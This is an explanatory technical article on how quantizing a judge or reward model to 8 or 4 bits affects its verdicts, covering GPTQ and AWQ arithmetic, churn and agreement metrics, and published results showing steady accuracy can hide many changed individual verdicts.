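# How quantizing a judge model changes the scores it gives

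## How a judge model produces a score, and how quantization alters the model

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of another model, the subject model. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. One evaluation can produce tens of thousands of answers, and every new version of the subject model produces a new set. Safety teams use judges for the same reason, for example to count how often a model helps with harmful requests.

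A large judge model is expensive to run, mainly because it takes up so much memory on graphics processors (GPUs). Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each of its internal numbers, in a format called BF16 or FP16. Quantization reduces the cost by replacing those numbers with 8-bit or 4-bit approximations. The quantized model differs slightly from the original, so an evaluator who swaps one for the other needs to know whether the scores change too.

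### Judging formats

The judge's prompt contains instructions, the text to grade, and often a rubric. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such prompts by the kind of answer they request. In the scoring format, the judge assigns a number, commonly from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some versions allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between good answers from a tie between bad ones. In the yes/no format, the judge decides whether a statement is true of the text, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. A multiple-choice format is rarer.

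Safety labels are a version of the yes/no format. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter judge from Meta that reads a list of forbidden content categories followed by a conversation. It must output "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the label is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. An evaluator can change the policy by editing the list in the prompt.

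In every format the result for one item is a verdict: a score, a preference or a label.

### Two ways to read a verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

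The first way to get a verdict is to let the judge write freely and then extract the verdict from its text. The prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) ask for an explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format that a simple program can find. Gu and colleagues point out that extraction sometimes fails because a judge may word the same preference in several ways, and a matching rule written for one wording misses the others.

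The second way uses the probabilities at the position where the verdict belongs. Inan and colleagues read Llama Guard's score from the probability of its first token, which lets an evaluator set a stricter or looser threshold for flagging. For numerical scores, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the most likely score (the mode) with the probability-weighted average of all possible scores (the mean).

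The choice between reporting the mode and the mean affects how visible a small disturbance is. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.45 to a score of 4 and 0.15 to a score of 5. The mode is 4 and the mean is 3.75. If quantization changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.43 and 0.13, the mode drops to 3, while the mean drops only to 3.69. Whether the mode changes depends on the decision margin, the gap between the logits of the top verdict and the next one. Here the margin was about 0.12 before quantization (the natural logarithm of 0.45/0.40), so a small change in the logits was enough to reverse the order.

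A judge that generates an explanation before its verdict has more places where rounding can change its output. If rounding changes one word early in the explanation, the judge generates the rest from different text, and the final verdict may differ even when its margin over the alternatives looks large.

### The arithmetic of quantization

Most of a language model's parameters are weights, which are numbers the model multiplies its inputs by before adding up the results. The basic procedure for quantizing them has four steps.

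1. Divide the weights into groups, often of 128.
2. For each group, set a scale Δ, the distance between neighbouring values that the low-precision format can represent.
3. Divide each weight by Δ, round to the nearest integer and store the integer: q = round(w/Δ).
4. When the model runs, multiply back to get the approximate weight: ŵ = Δ × q.

Take a group of four weights, 0.70, −0.34, 0.12 and 0.04. Signed 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.70/7 = 0.1 fits the largest weight exactly. The stored integers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and multiplying back gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. If the inputs are 1, 2, 1 and −1, the original weights produce

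0.70 − 0.68 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.10

and the quantized weights produce

0.70 − 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.00 = 0.20.

The output has doubled, although no weight changed by more than 0.04. Most of the error comes from the second weight, because its input is the largest.

At 8 bits the integers reach 127, so the scale shrinks to 0.70/127, or about 0.0055. The integers become 127, −62, 22 and 7, and the output is 0.0992 instead of 0.10. The error falls from 0.1 to 0.0008, partly by luck, because the individual errors nearly cancel in this example. A fairer comparison is the largest possible error in one weight, which is half a step. It falls from 0.05 to about 0.0028, a factor of 18.

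A real judge performs billions of such multiplications, and each layer passes its errors on to the next. According to a 2026 quantization guide from the software company Red Hat, the first layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the final layer, which computes the logits, usually stay at 16 bits. Quantization can still change the verdict, because the final layer's inputs carry the errors of the layers before it.

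### Round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ

The example used round-to-nearest, which rounds each weight to the closest available value without using information about the inputs. Two better-known methods run a small body of text, the quantization sample, through the model and choose the rounded weights so that each layer's output changes little on that text.

For a layer with weights W and sample inputs X, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) aims to find quantized weights Ŵ that minimize the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖². The method rounds the weights in sequence, and after each rounding it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the error.

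The same four weights show the effect. This example uses the single set of inputs above as the whole sample and omits a small stabilizing term in the real algorithm. Rounding −0.34 to −0.30 raises the output by 0.08. GPTQ spreads the correction over the two remaining weights, which both become 0.08. The third then rounds to 0.10, and GPTQ raises the fourth to 0.10 to compensate. The stored weights are 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The output is 0.10, the same as before quantization, although the fourth weight is further from its original value than plain rounding would have left it.

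*AWQ* (activation-aware weight quantization; Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the rounding error on the few weights that matter far more than the rest because large inputs multiply them. It multiplies these weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching inputs by s. In exact arithmetic this doesn't change the output, but it shrinks the rounding error on those weights by a factor of about s, provided that the largest weight in the group, and so the scale, stays the same. With s = 2 for the second weight in the example, −0.34 becomes −0.68, which rounds to −0.70 and is multiplied by an input of 1 instead of 2. Its contribution is then off by 0.02 instead of 0.08, and the output is again 0.10. Too large a factor raises the group's maximum and coarsens the grid for every other weight, so AWQ searches for suitable factors layer by layer.

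The gain over plain rounding depends on the setting. It is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For OPT-175B, an older open model, Frantar and colleagues report a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. With one scale per row of weights, perplexity is 8.37 with 4-bit GPTQ and 10.54 with 4-bit round-to-nearest. The differences are smaller when each group of 128 weights has its own scale. With such groups, Lin and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B's perplexity rises from 5.47 at 16 bits to 5.73 with 4-bit round-to-nearest, 5.69 with GPTQ and 5.60 with AWQ.

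GPTQ and AWQ both depend on the quantization sample. If the last input in the example changes from −1 to 1, the original output is 0.18. Plain rounding gives 0.20, the GPTQ weights give 0.30 and the AWQ weights give 0.10, so both fitted versions are now less accurate than plain rounding. A sample of one exaggerates the effect, but it also occurred when Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested it on both. Using the mismatched sample instead of the matching one raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ. The original GPTQ experiments used 128 passages from crawled websites. A judge's typical input, a rubric followed by one or two long answers, is not much like those passages, and neither group of researchers quantized a judge.

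All three methods work on a finished model. GPTQ took about four GPU hours to quantize a model with 175 billion parameters. Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights during training. The model computes with the rounded weights, and the training procedure updates the underlying unrounded weights using an approximate gradient, because rounding has no useful gradient. The model can then learn weights that still work well after rounding. This takes far more computation than the other three methods. It also changes the judge through further training as well as lower precision, so a changed verdict may come from either.

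### What the format names mean, and what they save

Labels such as W4A16 give the number of bits used for weights (W) and for activations (A), the intermediate values a model computes as it reads a particular text. W4A16, which GPTQ and AWQ models often use, means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, while W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Activations are harder to quantize than weights because a few of them are extremely large and force a coarser scale on the rest. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shifts part of this difficulty to the weights through a mathematically equivalent rescaling.

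An 8-bit number can be an integer (INT8), with evenly spaced values, or a floating-point number (FP8), whose values are further apart at larger magnitudes. "W8A8" can refer to either format, so it does not completely identify a judge on its own. The choice of format often depends on the hardware. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), a comparison of quantization formats, uses INT8 for NVIDIA's Ampere and older GPUs and FP8 for the later Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations.

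Q4_K_M is a quantization format from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. "Q4" stands for 4-bit weights. "K" refers to a family of formats that arrange weights in small blocks inside larger ones and quantize the scales as well. "M" stands for medium, a mixture that uses 6 bits for some of the more sensitive weight matrices. The average is roughly 4.8 bits per weight.

For a judge with 70 billion parameters, the weights alone take up about this much memory:

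| Format | Bits per weight | Activations | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 or FP16 | 16 | 16-bit | 140 GB |
| W8A8 (INT8 or FP8) | 8 | 8-bit | 70 GB |
| Q4_K_M | about 4.8 | depends on the hardware | 42 GB |
| W4A16, groups of 128 | about 4.15 | 16-bit | 36 GB |

The fractions of a bit in the W4A16 row store the scales. Layers that stay at 16 bits add a little more to the model's size, and the judge also needs working memory that grows with the length of its input. The original judge needs two 80 GB GPUs. An 8-bit copy fits on one with little room to spare, and a 4-bit copy fits easily.

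*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), which compiles measurements for mid-size open models, reports that W4A16 runs 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as BF16 when the model handles one request at a time. The speedup disappears at 256 simultaneous requests, though this result comes from a single model. Evaluators usually grade stored answers in large batches, so 4-bit weights help them mostly by saving memory.

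### Measuring the difference between two judges

Suppose the original judge and its quantized copy each label the same 100 answers as harmful or harmless.

| | Copy: harmful | Copy: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Original: harmful** | 15 | 5 |
| **Original: harmless** | 3 | 77 |

Churn is the share of items whose verdict differs:

churn = (number of items with different verdicts) / n = (5 + 3)/100 = 8%.

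The term comes from research on retrained models. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, applies the same formula to single tokens and calls the result the flip rate. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use "flips" only for answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Their figures understate churn because they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those changes would raise the figures by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

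Net shift is the change that remains after opposite changes cancel. For a label, it is the copy's rate minus the original's, here 18% − 20% = −2 percentage points. For numerical scores, it is the copy's average score minus the original's. With two labels, the size of the net shift cannot exceed churn, but the net shift can be zero at almost any level of churn.

Some churn would occur even without quantization, because changing the software, restarting it or grouping requests differently can slightly alter a model's output. This background churn is called the noise floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far one can shrink a decision model before its decisions change, cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that attributes only the churn above the noise floor to quantization.

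Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If A is the observed agreement and E the agreement one would expect from two judges who label independently at the same rates, then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

In the table, A is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.18 for "harmful" plus 0.80 × 0.82 for "harmless", or 0.692, so kappa is 0.228/0.308, about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. With the same 8% churn and an even split between harmful and harmless, it would be 0.84. Kappa values from two test sets with different shares of harmful answers are therefore not directly comparable. For scores on a scale, ordinary kappa treats a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 1 to 5, so evaluators often use a weighted version that penalizes large moves more.

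None of these measures reveals which judge is right. Calibration error does need correct labels, usually from people, because it compares a judge's confidence with its accuracy. The common form, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

If 60 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A quantized judge could keep every verdict and still have a different ECE, because quantization can change its probabilities without changing the order of the options.

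### Quantizing the judge and quantizing the subject

Many papers mention both quantization and judge models, but most quantize the model being judged rather than the judge. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a typical example, used three fixed judges to score explanations from Qwen2.5-7B at full precision and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. For explanations in ordinary prose, the average trustworthiness score fell from 4.67 to 4.00 with one judge and from 4.93 to 4.73 with another. For counterfactual explanations, some scores rose. Because only Qwen was quantized, these results don't show how quantizing the judges would change the scores. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in quantized models, has the same design. It compares judges with a human annotator on 80 answers, but the judges stay the same throughout.

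To isolate the effect of quantizing the judge, an experimenter must have the original and quantized judges grade the same answers. If the experimenter also quantizes the model that writes the answers and the average score falls, they cannot tell whether the answers got worse or the grading got harsher.

A study gives direct evidence about swapping judges if it quantizes the judge itself. Dutta and colleagues and Almeida Felicio quantized other models, so their evidence is indirect. So is the evidence from *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which computes Cohen's kappa between models and their quantized copies on benchmark questions. This evidence is still relevant, because a model answering a multiple-choice question and a judge choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" both pick one of a few tokens by comparing logits, and rounding disturbs those logits in the same way. The size of the effect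 is harder to predict for a judge, because it depends on how many items have small decision margins. A judge reading long answers against a rubric may have many more such items, or fewer, than a model taking a school-style test.

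## The view that a quantized judge can stand in for the original

The argument for using a quantized judge in place of the original is that it loses too little accuracy to matter. At 8 bits the loss is often hard to detect, and large models lose little even at 4 bits. Quantization also cuts memory use by half to three quarters. Direct tests of judges support this argument, as do much larger studies of models doing other tasks. The support is weaker for small models, very long inputs and certain combinations of model and quantization method.

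### Figures from the makers of judge models

Atla, a company that builds judge models, trained Selene 1 from the general-purpose model Llama-3.3-70B and tests it on 11 benchmarks that cover the scoring, yes/no and pairwise formats. It also distributes an 8-bit copy (W8A8), made with GPTQ and SmoothQuant, and reports that this copy loses less than 0.5% overall across benchmarks.

The choice of quantization sample makes the figure plausible. Atla used 512 items from Selene 1's own training data, so GPTQ fitted the rounded weights to grading prompts instead of general web text. Lin and colleagues found that a mismatched sample can reduce accuracy. Atla credits its sample for the small loss, but it doesn't compare its quantized copy with one made from ordinary text, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

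The text of Atla's model card gives an average over 11 benchmarks, without a breakdown by benchmark or judging format. This average can hide a larger loss on one benchmark, since a 5-point drop on one and no change on the other ten would lower it by only about 0.45 points. The card also omits the number of individual verdicts that changed.

The other maker, Flow AI, published figures for a much smaller judge, with 3.8 billion parameters. Its product page, *Flow-Judge-v0.1*, lists an F1 score of 0.96 for the original and 0.93 for the AWQ copy. Memory falls from 7.6 to 2.3 GB, which suggests 4-bit weights. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that the judge was right to flag. The 0.03 drop nearly doubles the judge's errors, from about 8 to about 15 for every 100 items it correctly flags.

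Both companies' figures are direct but weak evidence, because each company was testing its own product. Flow AI also gives no test size, error bars or AWQ settings, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Independent tests of quantized graders

Reward models offer better direct evidence. A reward model is a judge that scores an answer with a single number instead of writing text. Developers use them to train other models and to pick the best of several candidate answers.

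Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models and three text-generating judges to 4 bits, using GPTQ, round-to-nearest, and the NF4 and FP4 formats from the bitsandbytes library. Their main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. The table shows the results for six reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, each named by its base model and parameter count.

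| Reward model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Best 4-bit copy | Worst 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.5% | 85.5% (NF4) | 82.0% (FP4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 88.4% (NF4) | 84.2% (GPTQ) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.1% | 91.1% (NF4) | 88.7% (round-to-nearest) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.2% | 92.9% (round-to-nearest) | 91.7% (FP4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.9% | 94.5% (NF4) | 94.3% (round-to-nearest) |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 95.0% (GPTQ) | 94.3% (round-to-nearest) |

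The 8-billion-parameter model lost between 0.1 and 0.7 points, and only the round-to-nearest loss was statistically distinguishable from zero. The smallest model lost between 2.1 and 5.5 points. Among the text-generating judges, Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.07 points with round-to-nearest, but many of its individual verdicts changed. Shewale and colleagues didn't test AWQ or any 8-bit format, so their results can't confirm or contradict the makers' figures.

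In an older test, *xCOMET-lite* (Larionov, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2024) quantized xCOMET, a model trained on human ratings to score translations, at settings from 8 bits down to 2. The paper compared the model's scores with human judgments on more than 16,000 translations in three language directions, using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The larger version, with 10.7 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.433 at its original precision, 0.433 with 8-bit GPTQ and 0.435 with 3-bit GPTQ. Its peak memory fell from 22.3 GB to 13.8 GB at 8 bits and 8.0 GB at 3 bits. The smaller version, with 3.5 billion parameters, went from 0.421 to 0.420 at 8 bits and 0.408 at 3 bits.

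A correlation of this kind depends only on the order of the scores. If quantization raised every score by 0.05, the correlation would stay the same, but an evaluator who accepts every translation above a fixed threshold would accept more of them. xCOMET is also an encoder, unlike most judge models, so it outputs scores without generating text. Larionov and colleagues suggest that encoders may be less affected by the extreme activations that make language models hard to quantize. Their 3-bit result is therefore a poor guide to how a text-generating judge would perform at 3 bits.

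### Evidence from models doing other tasks

The indirect evidence covers far more models and methods. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić and colleagues report more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They tested W8A8 quantization in FP8 and INT8, and W4A16 quantization with GPTQ. They summarized the results as recovery, the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's.

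On an established set of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests, average recovery was 99.75% at 8 bits and 99.36% at 4 bits. The researchers had tuned the quantization settings on these tests, so they also checked recovery on a second, harder set. The lowest average recovery on that set was 96.1%, for the 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. On coding tests, recovery was 99.9% at 8 bits and 98.9% at 4 bits.

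Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so tests of quantized reasoning models are relevant to them. Kurtić and colleagues quantized six models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and tested them on difficult mathematics and science questions. At 4 bits, the five models with 7 billion parameters or more kept between 97.2% and 99.5% of their original scores. The sixth, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 93.5%.

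In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They quantized 12 models using GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and FP8, and tested them on 13 datasets. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 78.8 on the first six tests at 16 bits, and its 4-bit copies averaged between 78.5 and 78.7. Their FP8 versions of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters averaged within 0.7 points of the originals, both on these six tests and on a harder set.

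A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was too small to detect it. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies a stricter test to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It checks whether the final scores of 4-bit and 16-bit agents are equivalent to within 7.5 points. They were in seven of ten settings, and in the other three the estimates were too uncertain to establish equivalence. The paper also warns that steady final scores hide failures along the way. For a judge, 7.5 points would be a generous tolerance.

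### A larger judge in the same memory

An evaluator with a fixed amount of GPU memory often has to choose between a large judge at 4 bits and a small judge at 16 bits, rather than between a judge and its own quantized copy. Because a 4-bit weight takes about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit weight, the same memory holds a model with nearly four times as many parameters. The large judge is the better choice if the extra parameters add more accuracy than rounding removes.

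Among the reward models in the table, Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits needs about as much memory for its weights as Llama-3.2-1B at 16 bits, somewhat over 2 GB. Even the worst 4-bit copy of the 3B model scored 91.7%, against 88.4% for the unquantized 1B model. The accuracy advantage disappears with the larger models. The 8B model's 4-bit copies scored between 94.3% and 95.0%, and the 4B model scored 94.9% at 16 bits. The 4-bit 8B model still takes less memory, roughly 5 GB against 8 GB.

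xCOMET shows the same advantage, along with a cost. The larger version at 3 bits used 8.0 GB and reached a correlation of 0.435, while the smaller version at its original precision used 7.8 GB and reached 0.421. But on a consumer graphics card, the quantized large version scored about 3 translations per second and the small version about 30. Larionov and colleagues think unoptimized GPTQ software was the likely reason that quantization slowed the model down. A 4-bit copy made with different software scored about 9 per second, close to the speed of the unquantized large version, with a correlation of 0.429. An evaluator with millions of items to grade may care more about this difference than about memory.

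Studies of models answering questions or writing code point the same way:

- Lee and colleagues compared a 4-bit Llama-2-13B, which takes 6.5 GB, with a 16-bit Llama-2-7B, which takes 14 GB. With AWQ, the larger model averaged 57.8 on the first six tests and the smaller one 53.1.
- In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters completed 80.0% of tasks in about 6.5 GB. It was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 16-bit model with 4 billion parameters.

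Instruction following is an exception that matters for judges, which must apply a rubric and give the verdict in the right format. On IFEval, a test of whether models obey instructions, Llama-2-13B scored 37.5 at 16 bits. At 4 bits it scored about 33, below the 35.3 of the 16-bit Llama-2-7B.

More parameters also help less than the right training. In Flow AI's comparison, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 12.2 billion parameters, used 24 GB and had an F1 of 0.83. The AWQ copy of Flow Judge had an F1 of 0.93 and used a tenth of the memory. The argument for a larger model is strongest when both models come from the same family and have had similar training.

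A fixed memory budget is a good reason to start a new evaluation with a quantized large judge, but it doesn't justify mixing that judge's scores with older scores from the 16-bit original. A quantized judge can be more accurate than a smaller judge and still grade more harshly or leniently than the original.

### Small models at 4 bits

The smallest models lose the most at 4 bits in both the direct and the indirect studies. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B's average on the first six tests fell from 47.8 to 42.1 with AWQ and to 37.7 with GPTQ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the GPTQ copy solved 8%, down from the original's 33%. With 8-bit quantization (FP8), the model still averaged 47.7.

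There is no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe model sizes. Llama-3.2-3B lost about 1.8 points at 4 bits in the same experiment, and the reward model built on it lost between 0.3 and 1.5. These losses are moderate but exceed those of most larger models. The quantization method also matters more at small sizes. The reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.03 points with NF4 and 4.2 with GPTQ, even though GPTQ is more elaborate.

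Evaluators gain the least from 4-bit weights when the judge is small. A judge with 1 billion parameters takes about 2 GB at 16 bits and fits on almost any modern graphics card. An 8-bit copy halves the memory at much lower risk than a 4-bit copy.

### Models and methods that don't combine well

Larger models can also fail when a quantization method suits them badly. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied whether models can tell that they have been quantized, and measured how much accuracy each quantized copy lost. They tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BBH. The changes from the 16-bit scores were as follows.

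| Copy of Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro (65.2 at 16 bits) | BBH (58.1 at 16 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| AWQ, 8-bit | −18.8 | −23.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −25.5 | −22.7 |

Low precision can't explain the AWQ losses, because the 8-bit AWQ copy also failed, while GPTQ worked at both precisions. Izawa and colleagues conclude that AWQ and Gemma 3 are incompatible, though they don't identify the cause. AWQ caused no such problem in the other three models they tested. With 4-bit round-to-nearest, Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 points on MMLU-Pro but only 3.9 on BBH, so a test on BBH alone would have missed most of the damage.

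The two large studies of question answering disagree about whether AWQ or GPTQ is the better quantization method. Lee and colleagues found that AWQ usually beat GPTQ. Kurtić and colleagues found almost no difference on academic tests, but on chat and coding tasks GPTQ was ahead by 2.9 points for the 8B model and 0.8 for the 70B model. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to their settings, which included a better rule for limiting extreme weights and a higher-quality quantization sample.

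Settings may also explain a dispute about the largest model. Llama-3.1-405B scored 60.0 on MMLU-Pro, while Lee and colleagues' SmoothQuant copy scored 18.2. In response to an earlier version of that study, Kurtić and colleagues reported that careful tuning reduced the average loss of an 8-bit integer copy from about 10 points to 0.7. Two copies with the same format name can therefore differ greatly in quality, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for another made with different settings.

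### Long inputs

Most of these tests use prompts of no more than a few thousand tokens, but a judge that grades an agent's work may have to read a transcript many times longer. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Three of their five tasks used inputs of more than 64,000 tokens, and the other two required long answers.

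Across all five tasks, the two 8-bit methods lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 and 0.8 points. At 4 bits, AWQ lowered it by 1.8 points, GPTQ by 2.7 and NF4 by 6.9. The losses were larger when models had to find particular facts in long passages, and they grew with input length. At 128,000 tokens, the average loss at 4 bits reached 23 points.

The averages hide large differences between models. On a retrieval test in 26 languages, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6 with the same method. Losses also varied by language. NF4 copies lost 14 points on average in widely used languages other than English, while no 4-bit method lost more than 4.6 points in English.

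The task closest to judging was NoCha, in which a model reads a book and decides whether claims about it are true. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and the model gets credit only if it labels both correctly. Average losses were smaller on NoCha than on the retrieval tests, but the original models had little accuracy to lose, since they averaged only about 30% and guessing would give 25%. Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.1 points on NoCha when quantized with 8-bit GPTQ, although the same quantized model showed no similar decline on the retrieval tests. Evaluators therefore can't assume that 8 bits are enough for a judge that checks claims against long documents.

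### Hallucination detection and clinical questions

Lee and colleagues list hallucination detection among the tasks that quantized models find difficult. This would be a serious exception, because checking an answer for false statements is a judging task. Their evidence is that 4-bit copies of Llama-2-13B scored below the 16-bit 7B model on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Part of that gap existed before quantization, when the 13B model scored just under 44 and the 7B model scored 45.3. Quantization lowered the 13B model's score by only 0.3 points with AWQ, to 43.6, and by 2.2 points with GPTQ, to 41.7.

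*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested hallucination detection more directly. It compared five 16-bit models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions. One test, Med-HALT, had 1,000 medical items, half of them hallucinated. At 4 bits, scores changed by −3.8% to +0.6% relative to the original.

These results offer little reassurance because most of the models could barely do the task before quantization. Guessing would score 0.50, and three of the five models scored between 0.50 and 0.53 at 16 bits. One of them, Meditron-7B, scored exactly 0.500 at every precision, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer each time. Of the two models that were clearly better than chance, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.613 and Med42-8B fell from 0.659 to 0.634. Two models are too few to settle whether 4-bit weights harm hallucination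 detection.

On the same study's three tests of medical question answering, including Med-HALT, no 8-bit copy lost more than 1.9% of its original score. But at 4 bits, BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7% and Meditron-7B lost nothing.

The largest loss, 19.7%, is relative to a very low starting score. BioMistral-7B's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 0.213 to 0.171, or 4.2 percentage points. MedMCQA questions have four options, so both scores are below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Scores this low suggest a problem with how the model answered or how the researchers extracted its answers, and the drop may reflect that problem more than lost medical knowledge. The 19.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a competent judge would lose, though the wide range of losses still supports testing each model separately.

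One part of the study did quantize the grader. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, each model wrote a response and then judged whether that response met each criterion. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.494 to 0.380, while Med42-8B's rose from 0.300 to 0.328. Twagirayezu and Mitra treat the rise as a likely artifact of self-grading. The fall is just as hard to interpret, because the quantized model both wrote and graded the responses.

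## The view that equal average scores hide changed verdicts

Nearly all the evidence in favour of quantized judges compares overall figures, such as accuracy across a whole test. These figures can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change. On this view, an evaluator can find out whether a quantized judge gives the same verdicts as the original only by comparing the two item by item.

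Suppose the original judge and its quantized copy each label the same 1,000 answers. The copy changes 18 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and 12 from "safe" to "unsafe". Churn, the share of verdicts that changed, is 30/1,000, or 3.0%, but the unsafe rate changes by only (12 − 18)/1,000, or −0.6 percentage points. A reader who sees only that the unsafe rate fell from 20.0% to 19.4% will probably guess that about six verdicts changed.

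### Changed verdicts behind steady accuracy

Dutta and colleagues introduced this argument for compressed language models in 2024. Their test is indirect evidence about judge models. It compared six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, using chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between correct and incorrect.

Gains and losses nearly balance, although random changes would be expected to do more harm than good because most answers were correct to begin with. Dutta and colleagues traced the balance to the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best options. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. After 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes, 13.2% of the wrong answers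 changed, against 5.0% of the correct ones.

Gains and losses cancel even more easily when a judge has only two labels. On a four-option test, a wrong answer may change to another wrong one, but a wrong verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" always becomes right when it changes. Suppose a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and quantization changes 1% of its right verdicts and 9% of its wrong ones. Nine verdicts become wrong and nine become right, so accuracy stays at 90% even though 18 verdicts changed.

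Shewale and colleagues provide direct evidence by counting the verdicts that changed in their tests of 4-bit graders on RewardBench. The table shows four reward models and one text-generating judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Grader and 4-bit method | Change in accuracy (points) | Churn | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | −0.03 | 4.0% | 60 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, round-to-nearest | −0.34 | 3.0% | 50 | 40 |
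| Qwen3-8B, NF4 | −0.20 | 1.2% | 21 | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, round-to-nearest | −4.96 | 12.3% | 258 | 110 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, round-to-nearest | +0.07 | 6.4% | 94 | 96 |

The clearest case is the first row, where quantization reversed 119 of the reward model's 2,985 preferences. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that quantization had done nothing. Many verdicts can also change when the score improves. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller text-generating judge, gained 2.7 points with NF4, while 17% of its verdicts changed.

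Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in tests of social bias. They quantized ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in five ways each, and compared each copy's responses with the original's on 13 datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of responses flipped on two multiple-choice datasets and 21% on a dataset of multi-turn conversations.

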